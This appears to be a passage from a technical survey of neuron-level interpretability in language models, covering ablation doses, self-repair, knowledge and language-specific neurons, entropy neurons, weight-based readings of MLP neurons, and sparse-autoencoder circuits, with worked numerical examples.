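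Suppose a neuron has the value 4 on true statements and 2 on false ones. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, offer a scale for describing what each replacement does to such a neuron. If the neuron's value is $a$ on the original statement and $a'$ on a matching statement of the other kind, then replacing it with $v$ gives a dose of

$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}, \qquad m = \frac{a + a'}{2}, \qquad \Delta = a' - a$$

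A dose of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 reverses it. In the example, the midpoint $m$ is 3.

| Replacement | New value | Dose on a true statement | Dose on a false statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | −3 | 3 |
| Mean | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Resample, from a true statement | 4 | 1 | −1 |
| Resample, from a false statement | 2 | −1 | 1 |

Zero ablation makes every statement here look far more false than any real false statement does, so it does not remove the signal. Mean ablation works in this example because true and false statements are equally common and all pairs have the same two values. With real data, each pair has its own midpoint and difference, so using the mean can also change the value by a large amount. Resampling does nothing or reverses the signal, depending on which value is drawn.

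The same problem may affect the number units. Unit 988 stores a negative value for a singular subject and mostly keeps its input gate shut for a plural one, so zero is probably close to its normal value after a plural subject. Setting it to zero may therefore signal that the subject was not singular, rather than just remove information about number. This would explain why deleting the unit affects only singular subjects. The unit's role would be the same, but the experiment would be closer to changing a stored value than to removing a part.

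Li and Janson propose replacing a component with whichever constant damages the model's predictions least. This constant contains no information about the input either, so any extra damage from zero, mean or resample ablation must come from spoofing. They tested this on GPT-2 Small with sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which should end with "John". For the median component, the best constant caused 11% as much damage as zero ablation, 18% as much as resampling and 33% as much as mean ablation. The components were attention heads and whole MLP blocks, so the proportions could be different for single neurons.

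No fixed replacement value always does the least damage. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be neutral, yet Morcos and colleagues found that mean ablation did more damage than zero ablation in one of their image networks. Their units used ReLUs, so zero was at least a value they produced naturally.

In *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama compared the methods in several transformers. They use "neurons" to mean the entries of an attention head's output before the attention layer's final matrix. They replaced the values of a random half of these neurons and measured how often the model's top prediction was correct. They also tried "peak" ablation, which sets each neuron to its most common value.

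| Replacement | OPT 1.3B | Mistral 7B | RoBERTa Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.1% | 60.1% | 73.0% |
| Peak | 44.5% | 51.3% | 52.6% |
| Mean | 42.4% | 49.7% | 51.1% |
| Zero | 41.8% | 48.0% | 48.7% |
| Resample | 26.0% to 29.9% | 17.9% to 27.0% | 16.1% to 24.8% |

Most of these neurons have values centred on zero, which explains why the first three replacements give similar results. Resampling was much worse, but it replaced the values of half of the neurons at once, using values from random characters, random tokens or model-generated text. The choice of method mattered less in *Successor Heads* (2023), a study of attention heads that help continue sequences such as days of the week, where switching from mean to resample ablation had little effect on one of the main results.

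### How later layers compensate

Even a well-chosen replacement can understate a component's importance, because later layers respond to the change. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a 7-billion-parameter language model as it completed factual statements. They replaced the output of one attention layer with its output on other prompts. In their examples, a later attention layer then raised the correct word's score more than before, making up part of the loss. The later MLP layers, which had been lowering that score, now lowered it less.

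Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured this compensation for single attention heads on ordinary text. Each component adds something directly to the score, or logit, of the correct next token. If nothing compensated, resampling a head would change the token's score by exactly as much as it changed the head's own contribution. They therefore define

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}$$

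where $\Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}$ is the change in the head's direct contribution. If a head normally adds 0.5 and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Many heads in the later layers of several models showed self-repair, but it was rarely complete and varied greatly between tokens. Sometimes it more than made up for the head's removal, so the model did better without the head. Part of the self-repair, possibly 30%, comes from normalisation. Removing a head usually shortens the residual stream's vector, so LayerNorm divides the vector by a smaller number, which enlarges all the remaining contributions. Small groups of MLP neurons also contribute, because they normally erase some of what earlier components have written and erase less when the head's output is missing.

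Ahmad and colleagues traced such effects between single MLP neurons. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false, using pairs of statements that differed in a single fact. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, they gave neuron 11065 in layer 18 the value it has on the other statement of the pair. This reduced the margin between the scores of the right and wrong answers, summed over both statements, from 7.78 to 3.67, or by 53%. In Gemma, Qwen and Mistral models, doing the same to two neurons reduced the margin by 54% to 57%.

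These figures are for reversing the neurons' signal (a dose of −1). Removing the signal would be half as large a change. If the margin responds roughly in proportion, the Llama neuron accounts for about a quarter of the margin, which is still a lot for one of more than 450,000 MLP neurons.

The researchers then varied the dose and measured how much certain later neurons, and some directions that combine several neurons, contributed to the right answer. For 68 of 81, the contribution $E_r$ depended on the dose approximately along a straight line:

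$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

Suppose $\text{own}_r$ is 0.5 and $\gamma_r$ is −1. In the unchanged model, where $\lambda$ is 1, this neuron contributes −0.5, so it works against the right answer. When the earlier neuron's signal disappears, $\lambda$ is 0 and this neuron contributes 0.5. Its contribution rises only because it no longer opposes the missing signal, though the rise can look like compensation for the loss. Ahmad and colleagues call such neurons counterweights, and 52 of the 68 were counterweights. The other 16 had positive slopes and passed the signal on.

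The researchers fitted the straight lines at doses of 1, 0 and −1, and the lines also predicted the contributions at 0.5 and −0.5 reasonably well. This is good evidence against the idea that backup neurons switch on only when something breaks. However, the researchers tested only one task and one position in the text, and they chose the later neurons because their output weights promote or suppress words such as "true" and "lie". The proportion of counterweights among neurons in general could be quite different.

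The rest of a network can compensate for a deleted neuron, which can make an important neuron look dispensable. This is a problem for every study that found little effect from deleting a neuron. It is a smaller problem for the translation results, because Bau and colleagues erased neurons after the encoder had finished, so only the decoder could compensate.

### Steering a translation with one neuron

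Deleting a neuron can show that it matters without showing what it stands for. Bau and colleagues therefore tried to change the tense, number or gender of a translated word by adjusting a few neurons in the encoder's hidden state for that word. Their protocol has five steps:

1. Label the words of the source sentences and their translations for the property, such as tense.
2. Use an alignment program to work out which source word each translated word comes from.
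3. Rank the encoder's neurons by how well each one alone predicts the property of the translated word.
4. Set the top neurons to a new value $\alpha$ on each source word that has the property, and translate again.
5. Count a success if the source word now aligns with a translated word that has the desired property.

The new value depends on the neuron's average activation for the original property, $\mu_1$, and for the desired one, $\mu_2$:

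$$\alpha = \mu_1 + \beta(\mu_1 - \mu_2)$$

As printed, the formula needs a negative $\beta$ to move the neuron in the right direction. If a neuron averages −0.4 for the past tense and 0.2 for the present, a $\beta$ of −1 sets it to 0.2, its average for the present. A $\beta$ of −2 overshoots to 0.8.

Tense was the easiest property to control. These are the results of adjusting only the best tense neuron in the English–Spanish model, with the most successful $\alpha$:

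| Original tense | Now past | Now present | Both | Neither | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past (1,225 words) | 85 | 820 | 9 | 311 | 67% |
| Present (3,235 words) | 1,586 | 256 | 30 | 1,363 | 49% |

The translation kept the original tense alone in only 7% to 8% of cases. In many of the failures, the source word no longer aligned with any word that had a tense. Bau and colleagues count this as a partial success, but it could also mean that the translation had become worse. Overall quality fell by about 2 BLEU points at the best success rate. Some loss is unavoidable, because even a flawless sentence in the present tense doesn't match a reference in the past tense.

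In one example, changing the value of a tense neuron changed the French translation of "The committee supported the efforts of the authorities" from "Le Comité a appuyé les efforts des autorités" to "Le Comité appuie les efforts des autorités". "Supported" became "supports", and everything else stayed the same. For Spanish, setting the tense neuron to 0 was enough to turn the past tense into the present. Deletion experiments do the same thing to a neuron, and here it changed the meaning in a specific way instead of just removing information.

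The French example required a value of −20, and similar examples needed 10 for Arabic and −50 for Chinese. An LSTM's hidden state can only take values between −1 and 1, so the decoder had never encountered anything like these values in training. It still produced a grammatical sentence in the intended tense, which is good evidence that it gets information about tense from this neuron. But, as with Antverg and Belinkov's very large shifts in BERT, such a large change doesn't show that the neuron's ordinary variation is enough to determine the tense. An equally large change to a neuron unrelated to tense would have been a useful control.

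Number and gender were harder to control. With the five best neurons, the success rate was 37% for number and 21% for gender, and adjusting more neurons did not help. Bau and colleagues suspect that these properties are more distributed than tense.

The examples suggest that the difficulty with gender may come from a lack of suitable synonyms as well as from the way the model encodes gender. Adjusting a number neuron changed the Spanish for "The interested parties" from "Las partes interesadas" to the singular "La parte interesada", and the model changed the article and adjective to match. But most Spanish nouns have a fixed gender, so changing it means finding a different noun. When a gender adjustment worked on this phrase, the model replaced "partes" with the masculine "partidos".

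Bau and colleagues describe these examples as cherry-picked. Extreme adjustments also produced nonsense, such as "Gran útil" ("Great useful") for "The interested parties", although the output was singular, as intended.

### Knowledge neurons in BERT

Tense is a simple property with few values. *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (2021) makes the bolder claim that a few neurons in BERT express a particular fact, such as Ottawa being the capital of Canada. It studies the MLP neurons inside BERT's feed-forward networks, whereas most BERT studies examined hidden-state dimensions.

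The researchers gave BERT factual sentences with a missing word and used an attribution method to estimate how much each neuron contributed to the correct answer. Suppressing the neurons it identified weakened the model's expression of the fact, and amplifying them strengthened it. These neurons also tended to activate on other text that expressed the same fact. In two preliminary case studies, the researchers tried to update or erase facts by changing the neurons.

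The experiments show that the neurons influence an answer, but "knowledge" implies more than that. Someone who knows that Ottawa is Canada's capital can also reason with that fact, and the paper doesn't show whether BERT can. The paper also contains little about how knowledge neurons interact.

*What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) argues that the knowledge neuron thesis is at best an oversimplification. It traces the thesis to Geva and colleagues, who compared an MLP block to a memory in 2021. In their account, a neuron's input weights act as a key that detects a pattern, and its output weights supply a value that changes the predictions. But the patterns Geva and colleagues found were often shallow, such as periods of time that end in the letter "a".

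The critique shows that the same editing methods can also change grammatical behaviour that few people would call a stored fact, such as whether a model writes "this" or "these" before a noun. It also finds that edits to facts often fail to carry over when the statement is reworded or reversed. Both results suggest that the edited neurons promote certain words after certain patterns, a role that may be interpretable but is narrower than storing a fact.

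Gurnee and colleagues found weak effects when they removed individual fact neurons from GPT-style models, which is also evidence against assigning a fact to one neuron.

### Language-specific neurons

Researchers have made similar claims about whole languages. *Language-Specific Neurons* (2024) looks for MLP neurons in multilingual models such as LLaMA-2 and BLOOM that activate mainly on one or two languages. For each neuron, it computes the fraction $p_k$ of tokens in language $k$ on which the activation is above zero. It then rescales these fractions to add up to 1 and computes their entropy, a measure of how evenly they are spread:

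$$\mathrm{LAPE} = -\sum_k p'_k \log p'_k, \qquad p'_k = \frac{p_k}{\sum_j p_j}$$

Language activation probability entropy (LAPE) is the entropy of a neuron's activation rates across languages, after those rates are rescaled to sum to 1. Suppose a neuron activates on 45% of French tokens, 2% of German, 2% of Spanish and 1% of Chinese. The rescaled rates are 0.90, 0.04, 0.04 and 0.02, which give a score of 0.43. A neuron that is equally active in all four languages scores 1.39. But a neuron that activates on only 0.45%, 0.02%, 0.02% and 0.01% of tokens also scores 0.43, so the method needs a threshold to exclude neurons that are rarely active.

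The label "language-specific" can be misleading. According to *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025), the original study selected the 1% of neurons with the lowest scores. This procedure always finds some neurons, however weak their preferences, and it includes neurons that several languages share. The number of neurons selected also depends on the definition. *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons* (2025) compares LAPE with a looser rule that accepts any neuron active in every sentence of a language. The looser rule selects many more neurons, with considerable overlap between languages.

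A neuron that activates only on Japanese may just detect Japanese characters. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) finds that models represent a language's writing system more than its structure.

Interventions have given mixed results. *CRANE* reports the most direct failure, in which removing the neurons that LAPE selected for a language had less effect than removing random ones. That test used multiple-choice questions, which the model could answer without writing anything in that language.

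Results are more favourable on tests that require the model to write. *Language Arithmetics* (2025) activated language-specific neurons while models worked on four multilingual benchmarks. This improved performance across languages more consistently in translation and question answering than in reading comprehension and judging whether one sentence follows from another. On the last two tasks, activating the neurons of a distant language sometimes made performance worse.

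The two studies used different models and interventions, but the results of both fit the idea that these neurons affect which language a model writes in more than how well it understands that language. If so, better translation scores may not reflect better understanding. The translation scores are BLEU scores, which rise when a model stops answering in the wrong language, even if its translations are otherwise no better.

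*Language Arithmetics* also switched off the neurons for widely used languages one after another in Llama-3.1-8B. The model then answered in other languages instead. It still gave some answers in English, Spanish and French even with the neurons for those languages off, so other neurons also lead the model to write in them.

*The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) provides more evidence that the language of an answer is partly separate from its content. It identifies neurons that seem to move a model's internal representation towards the output language, and switches off the top 1,000 of them in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Some answers were then in a different language but still fitted the question, while others mixed two languages. In Aya Expanse 8B, many outputs also contained repetitions, so the group evidently does more than choose a language. An experiment on 1,000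 neurons at once cannot show what any one of them does.

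## Roles inferred from a neuron's weights

Deleting a neuron shows what it does on the inputs a researcher tests. An MLP neuron's input and output weights are the same for every input, so researchers can also try to read its role directly from them.

The translation and BERT studies hardly used weights as evidence. Bau and colleagues studied encoder neurons, which affect the translated words only through attention and the decoder. A hidden-state dimension in BERT has no output vector of its own, because each later layer applies a different matrix to the hidden state. Lakretz and colleagues came closest to using such evidence when they traced weights from an LSTM's number units to the scores of singular and plural verbs.

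### Keys and values

The comparison of a feed-forward block to a memory, from which the knowledge neuron thesis grew, comes from Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*. Without its biases, the block computes

$$\mathrm{FF}(x) = \sum_i f(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i$$

where the key $k_i$ contains the input weights of neuron $i$, the value $v_i$ contains its output weights, and $f$ is the nonlinearity. Each term is one neuron's contribution. If $x \cdot k_i$ is 3 and $f$ is a ReLU, the neuron adds three times $v_i$ to the stream. If it is −3, the neuron adds nothing.

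To find out what the keys respond to, the researchers sampled ten neurons from each layer of a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text. For each neuron, a graduate student looked for patterns in the 25 sentence beginnings that activated it most strongly. Every neuron had at least one pattern, and the average was 3.6. In layers 1 to 9, most patterns were superficial, such as text ending with the word "substitutes". Higher layers had more patterns based on meaning, such as text about TV shows. These results would be more convincing with a control, since Bolukbasi and colleagues found that random directions in BERT produce patterns as often as neurons do.

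Geva and colleagues then multiplied each value by the model's output embeddings to rank the vocabulary. They checked whether the top-ranked word was the one that followed the neuron's top example. The words almost never matched in layers 1 to 10, but the match rate rose to 3.5% in the upper layers, compared with 0.0004% for a random guess. Keys and values are therefore linked, but the vast majority of neurons fail this test. One of the best cases is a neuron in layer 15 that favours the word "part", which was the next word in 92% of the neuron's 50 top examples, such as "owing in large".

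A single neuron also rarely determines a block's output. A typical input activated 10% to 50% of a layer's 4,096 neurons. In at least 68% of cases, the block's top word was not the top word of any of its neurons.

The key-value view is still in use. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), for example, starts from the same sum.

### The effect of one neuron on each word

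In a GPT-style model, the unembedding matrix $W_U$ has one row for each token in the vocabulary. If a neuron has output weights $w_{out}$, each entry of $W_U w_{out}$ is how much the neuron raises or lowers one token's score per unit of activation, before normalisation.

Suppose a model has a residual stream of three dimensions and a vocabulary of four words. Neuron P has the output weights (2, 0.5, 0), and neuron Q has (0, 0, 5).

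| Word | Row of the unembedding matrix | Effect of P | Effect of Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | (1, 1, 0) | 2.5 | 0 |
| dog | (1, −1, 0) | 1.5 | 0 |
| ran | (−1, 1, 0) | −1.5 | 0 |
| sat | (−1, −1, 0) | −2.5 | 0 |

The effect of P on "cat" is 2 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 2.5. P raises the scores of both nouns and lowers those of both verbs. Q has larger weights but changes no score, because every word's row has a 0 in the third dimension.

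With GPT-2's 50,257 tokens, the effects form a distribution. Gurnee and colleagues used its shape to define three families of neurons in GPT-2 Medium:

| Family | Shape of the distribution | Example | Location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | High kurtosis, positive skew | Raises whole numbers from 1700 to 2050 | Increasingly common after the middle of the network |
| Suppression | High kurtosis, negative skew | Lowers tokens that contain an opening parenthesis | Mostly the last few layers |
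| Partition | High variance | Raises tokens that begin with a space and lowers the others | Later layers |

Prediction and suppression neurons have high kurtosis because they strongly affect a few tokens and leave most of the vocabulary almost unchanged. Nearly all the universal neurons in later layers belong to one of the three families. The shift from prediction to suppression appeared in all five copies of GPT-2 Medium. GPT-2 uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, which might have caused the pattern. The researchers therefore also checked five Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters and found largely the same results.

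Neurons that suppress years activate far more often when the next token is a year, although one might expect them to activate when a year would be out of place. Only their activations could have revealed this, because the weights show which tokens a neuron affects but not when it affects them. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that these neurons activate when a year is plausible but not certain. Many neurons promote or suppress the same set of tokens, and if their errors are partly independent, together they may give a better estimate than any one of them.

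Gurnee and colleagues also found neurons that effectively switch off an attention head by making it attend to the start-of-text marker, from which it collects very little.

### Entropy neurons

One neuron in the last layer of GPT-2 Medium behaves like neuron Q. It has the 15th-largest weights in the model, but its effects vary less from token to token than those of any other neuron. As with universal neurons, its large weights suggest that it does something useful. When Gurnee and colleagues fixed its activation at high values, the ranking of the correct next token barely changed, but the entropy of the predictions rose, meaning the model spread probability more evenly over the tokens.

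Stolfo and colleagues worked out how these entropy neurons operate. GPT-2 Small's unembedding matrix converts the 768-dimensional residual stream into token scores, but about a dozen directions in the stream have almost no direct effect on any score. The entropy neurons write almost exclusively to these directions. The final LayerNorm divides the whole stream by its standard deviation, which depends on these directions too, so a large value in one of them shrinks all the scores and brings them closer together.

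Neuron Q does this in the four-word example. Suppose the stream is (3, 1, 0) before Q activates and (3, 1, 5) afterwards. For simplicity, assume the normalisation only divides by the root mean square of the entries, as in LLaMA models. The divisor then rises from 1.83 to 3.42.

| Word | Score without Q | Probability without Q | Score with Q | Probability with Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 2.19 | 72.2% | 1.17 | 54.8% |
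| dog | 1.10 | 24.2% | 0.59 | 30.5% |
| ran | −1.10 | 2.7% | −0.59 | 9.5% |
| sat | −2.19 | 0.9% | −1.17 | 5.3% |

The order of the words stays the same, but the model becomes less confident.

To test this explanation, Stolfo and colleagues separated a neuron's direct effect on the scores from its effect through normalisation. They replaced the activation $n_i$ with its mean $\bar n_i$, which changes the final stream from $x$ to

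$$x_{-i} = x + (\bar n_i - n_i)\, w_{out}^{(i)}$$

They then measured the change in the model's loss $L$ in two ways:

$$\mathrm{TE}_i = \mathbb{E}\,\big|L(\mathrm{LN}(x_{-i})) - L(\mathrm{LN}(x))\big|, \qquad \mathrm{DE}_i = \mathbb{E}\,\big|L(\mathrm{LN}_x(x_{-i})) - L(\mathrm{LN}(x))\big|$$

LayerNorm computes a new divisor for the altered stream when measuring the total effect, TE, but keeps the original divisor, as the subscript in $\mathrm{LN}_x$ indicates, when measuring the direct effect, DE. If the average change in loss is 0.04 for TE and 0.008 for DE, then $1 - \mathrm{DE}/\mathrm{TE}$ is 0.8, and about 80% of the effect depends on normalisation.

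The two effects were about the same for 100 random neurons in GPT-2 Small but differed substantially for six entropy neurons. The share of the effect that depends on normalisation was around 80% for the entropy neurons of GPT-2 Small, LLaMA2 7B and Phi-2, but 30% to 40% for those of Pythia and Gemma models. The mechanism therefore exists in several model families, but in some it accounts for less than half of these neurons' effect.

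One of the six, neuron 2378, seems to reduce the model's loss when it is confidently wrong. In a sentence about skin treatments, GPT-2 Small wrongly predicted that "otherapy" would follow "Mes". The neuron was active and reduced the resulting loss. It slightly increases the loss on correct predictions. Its effect is greatest in repeated text, where the model can make very confident predictions by copying earlier text. When the researchers repeated a sequence of 100 tokens and kept the neuron's activation from rising above its usual level, the entropy fell by up to 70%. In natural text with repeated phrases, it fell by up to 20%.

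Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, tested the mechanism by removing LayerNorm from GPT-2 models. They replaced its varying divisor with a constant, one layer at a time, and trained the models further to adapt. In the original GPT-2 Medium, replacing the activation of any of three entropy neurons with its mean raised the loss. Without LayerNorm, doing so had no effect. Further training alone weakened the effect but did not eliminate it, so removing normalisation contributed to the result. The altered model was also overconfident, with an average entropy of 2.53 instead of 2.86. Baroni and colleagues suspect that the loss of the entropy neurons' effect is only part of the reason.

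### Token-frequency neurons

When a model can't infer the next token from context, it can still do fairly well by predicting common tokens. Stolfo and colleagues found that Pythia-410M's less certain predictions tend to be closer to the token frequencies in its training data. They looked for neurons that control how close the predictions are to those frequencies.

They first built a vector $v$ containing the logarithm of each token's frequency, minus the average of these logarithms. Then they replaced a neuron's activation with its mean, which changes the scores from $l$ to $l_{-i}$, and restored the part of the change that lies along $v$:

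$$\tilde l_{-i} = l_{-i} + \frac{(l - l_{-i}) \cdot v}{\lVert v \rVert^2}\, v$$

If restoring this part removes much of the neuron's effect on the loss, the neuron works largely by making common tokens more or less likely relative to rare ones. Several neurons in the last layer of Pythia-410M met this criterion. In GPT-2 Small and Pythia-1B, this part accounted for roughly 60% of the effect of some neurons. For others, the figure was negative because the part along $v$ partly cancelled the rest of their effect. The percentages are therefore not strictly shares of the total effect.

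Neuron 417 in the last layer of Pythia-410M lowers the scores of common tokens and raises those of rare ones. This usually moves the model's predictions closer to the overall token frequencies, though one would expect the opposite from the neuron's output weights alone. Stolfo and colleagues infer that the model otherwise predicts common tokens too often.

Entropy and token-frequency neurons don't fit a definition of interpretability based on input features, because a person can describe how they affect the model's predictions but not necessarily which texts activate them.

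### Dead neurons and token detectors in OPT

In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) combined weights with a simple measure of activation to study OPT models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. These models use ReLU, so every MLP neuron is either active or outputs exactly zero.

Many neurons were "dead", meaning that they never activated in a sample of more than 20 million tokens from sources including Wikipedia, court documents and computer code. Nearly all the dead neurons were in the first half of the network, and larger models had more of them. In some layers of the largest model, over 70% of neurons were dead. Some dead neurons may respond to patterns too rare to appear in the sample, but most neurons in these layers still have no role that a study of ordinary text could find. This also makes high redundancy less surprising.

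Other neurons in the first half detect particular tokens. A neuron counted as a token detector if it activated at least 95% of the time on each of one to five tokens, and those tokens accounted for at least 95% of its activations. This test is much stricter than a list of top examples because it covers weak activations too. The 66-billion-parameter model had 5,351 such neurons, usually for variants of one word, such as "title", "titles" and "Title". Each layer detected mostly different tokens from the layers before it, and together the layers covered over 10,000 tokens. Larger models also had more neurons that detect sequences of two or three tokens.

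Surprisingly, the output vectors of more than 80% of these detectors point away from the tokens that activate them. The "title" neuron, for example, promotes possible next tokens such as "holder" but suppresses "title" itself. Voita and colleagues conclude that these neurons remove information about the current token. This makes sense, since the residual stream starts with an embedding of the current token and must end with a prediction of the next one. However, the researchers did not delete the neurons to check whether the information survives without them.

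The 350-million-parameter model had no dead neurons and did not show the same sparse response to tokens. It applies LayerNorm after each attention and feed-forward block, while the other models apply it before. BERT also applies LayerNorm after each block, so the findings from the other models may not carry over to BERT's MLP neurons.

### Position neurons in OPT and in translation models

Some OPT neurons depend on a token's position and hardly at all on the text. To find them, Voita and colleagues compared how often a neuron is active at each position $p$, written $f_p$, with how often it is active overall, $f$:

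$$I = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{p=1}^{T}\Big[f_p \log\frac{f_p}{f} + (1-f_p)\log\frac{1-f_p}{1-f}\Big]$$

Here $T$ is the text length, 2,048. A neuron that is active half the time at every position scores 0. One that is always active in the first half of a text and never in the second scores 0.69, using natural logarithms. The cutoff was 0.05.

In the smallest model, ten neurons in the second layer switch on and off over regular ranges of positions. Their ranges are shifted copies of one another, and together they cover the whole text. These neurons each have a precise role, but the model can locate a token only by combining them. The larger models have no neurons of this kind and seem to track position less exactly.

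Position neurons were also among the clearest findings of Bau and colleagues in LSTM translation encoders, so two very different designs have single neurons that track position. Bau and colleagues measured the share of variance that position explains, which shows how closely a continuous activation follows position, whereas the OPT score depends only on whether a neuron is on or off. An LSTM has to keep track of position as it processes the input, while OPT receives an embedding for each position. However, a small model that Voita and colleagues trained without position embeddings also developed position neurons, though none with the regular on-off pattern.

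These neurons are a problem for the key-value view because they don't respond to textual patterns, and their output weights do not seem to promote any meaningful set of words.

### What the weights leave out

Multiplying a neuron's output weights by the unembedding matrix captures only its direct effect on the output. A neuron in an early layer also changes the input of every later layer, and these indirect effects may be much larger than the direct one. Stolfo and colleagues studied only the last layer for this reason. In Ahmad and colleagues' study of true and false statements, many later neurons changed their contribution when a single earlier neuron changed, which shows how much indirect effects can matter.

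The method also assumes that every layer represents words the same way the output does. Geva and colleagues call this assumption naive, and it may explain why their values predicted almost nothing in the lower layers. Even on the direct path, researchers usually treat the divisor in the final normalisation as fixed. Baroni and colleagues found that the resulting error for attention heads in GPT-2 Small averaged 49% of the size of the true direct effect. For an entropy neuron, treating the divisor as fixed leaves out most of the effect.

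Newer models add another complication. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, studied 12 models, including versions of Llama, Gemma and Qwen, in which each MLP neuron has two sets of input weights. In most of these models, its activation is

$$\mathrm{Swish}(w_{gate} \cdot x)\,(w_{in} \cdot x)$$

where Swish is a smooth function similar to ReLU. The second factor can be negative, so the same neuron can promote a word in one context and suppress it in another. The output weights alone don't show which it will do.

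Gerstner and Schütze compared the directions of a neuron's input weights ($w_{in}$) and output weights ($w_{out}$). If the two point in similar directions, the neuron strengthens what it detects (enrichment). If they point in opposite directions, the neuron weakens it (depletion). In Llama-3.2-3B, about a quarter of neurons write to a direction similar or opposite to one they read, and in layers 7 to 11 about half do. Over 80% of these neurons perform a form of enrichment in which the gate depends on a separate condition.

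In all 12 models, enrichment was most common in the early-middle layers, and the last layers tended towards depletion. But in GPT-2, neurons with opposite input and output weights are mostly in early layers, and OPT's early token detectors also suppress the tokens they detect, so roles inferred from weights in one architecture may not apply to another. Gerstner and Schütze suggest that enrichment neurons add related concepts, such as "Dublin" after "Ireland", but they have not yet tested this by ablation.

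Neuron 9634 in the last layer of OLMo-7B, a depletion neuron, shows why weights need checking against activations. Its weights suggest that it removes "again" from the prediction, and it often does, for example where the next word is "meanwhile" or "instead". But after "once", when "again" is already a weak candidate, Swish takes a small negative value, which reverses the neuron's effect and makes "again" more likely.

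## Neurons as units of circuits

Neurons whose roles a person could describe can still be poor units for explaining a model if even a simple behaviour involves thousands of them. To explain how a model performs a task, researchers look for a circuit, a subset of the model's components and connections that accounts for its behaviour on that task. From 2023 on, many researchers switched from neurons to the units of sparse autoencoders when building circuits. In 2026, neurons matched autoencoder units on a benchmark where they had earlier done far worse.

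### How a sparse autoencoder works

If a layer stores features in overlapping directions, as superposition theory proposes, its neurons are the wrong axes for reading it. A sparse autoencoder tries to learn better ones. It converts an activation vector $x$ into a much longer list $f$, then rebuilds $x$ from that list:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_E(x - b_D) + b_E), \qquad \hat{x} = W_D f + b_D$$

Each entry of $f$ is the activation of one unit, and the matching column of $W_D$, which always has length 1, is that unit's direction. Training minimises

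$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \hat{x} - x \rVert_2 + \lambda \lVert f \rVert_1$$

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt vector, and the second keeps most units off. Suppose the vector is (3, 4). With one unit for each axis, the autoencoder needs activations of 3 and 4, for a penalty of $7\lambda$. With a unit that points in the direction (0.6, 0.8), it needs only one activation of 5, for a penalty of $5\lambda$. Both versions rebuild the vector exactly, so the penalty favours the second if this direction appears often in the data.

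In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken and colleagues applied the method to a transformer with one layer and 512 MLP neurons, using an autoencoder with 4,096 units. One author rated neurons and units on a 14-point scale without knowing which was which. The median neuron scored 0, meaning he couldn't form any hypothesis about it, while the median unit scored 12. This compared the units with true MLP neurons, but it measured how easy they are to describe, not how many are needed to explain a behaviour.

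### Circuits for subject-verb agreement

Marks and colleagues counted how many units subject-verb agreement requires, a behaviour that Lakretz and colleagues had traced to two number units in an LSTM. They trained autoencoders on the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream of each layer of Pythia-70M, with 64 units per dimension.

| Structure | Start of sentence | Correct verb |
|---|---|---|
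| Simple | The parents | are |
| Within a relative clause | The athlete that the managers | like |
| Across a relative clause | The athlete that the managers like | does |
| Across a prepositional phrase | The secretaries near the cars | have |

Each sentence has a partner in which the subject's number is different, such as "The parent". The measure $m$ is the difference between the log probabilities of the two verb forms. To find out whether a unit matters, one can change its activation from $a$, its value on the original sentence, to $a'$, its value on the partner, and see how much $m$ changes. This is the unit's indirect effect:

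$$\mathrm{IE} = m(x \mid a \leftarrow a') - m(x) \approx \frac{\partial m}{\partial a}\,(a' - a)$$

The exact version requires a separate run of the model for every unit. The approximation on the right covers all units at once, but it fails when $m$ does not respond linearly. Suppose $m$ contains the term $\mathrm{ReLU}(a - 3)$ and $a$ goes from 2 to 5. The true effect is 2, but the gradient at the starting point is 0, so the estimate is 0. Integrated gradients instead averages the gradient at several points between the two values. The gradient is 0 for the first third of the distance and 1 for the rest, so the average is ⅔ and the estimate is ⅔ × 3 = 2, which is correct. Marks and colleagues used ten points and kept the units with the largest estimated effects. They treated each unit at each position in the sentence as a separate node.

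They then tested a circuit $C$ by setting everything outside it to its average value. If $M$ is the full model and $\varnothing$ is the model with everything averaged, then

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

If $m$ is 5 for the full model, 4 for the circuit and 1 when everything is averaged, the circuit's faithfulness is 0.75. Completeness applies the same formula to everything except the circuit. It should be close to 0, because otherwise the rest of the model can do the task on its own.

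Fewer than 100 autoencoder nodes explained most of the model's performance, while it took about 1,500 neurons to explain half. Replacing the activations of a few autoencoder nodes with their averages was enough to destroy the model's performance, but doing so with neurons required replacing hundreds.

These figures somewhat overstate the autoencoders' performance. Their reconstructions miss 1% to 15% of the variance in the activations, and the circuits can include what is missing as "error" nodes. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that an error node cannot be fairly compared with a neuron, because each error node is an entire vector. Without the error nodes for the residual stream, the circuits explained much less.

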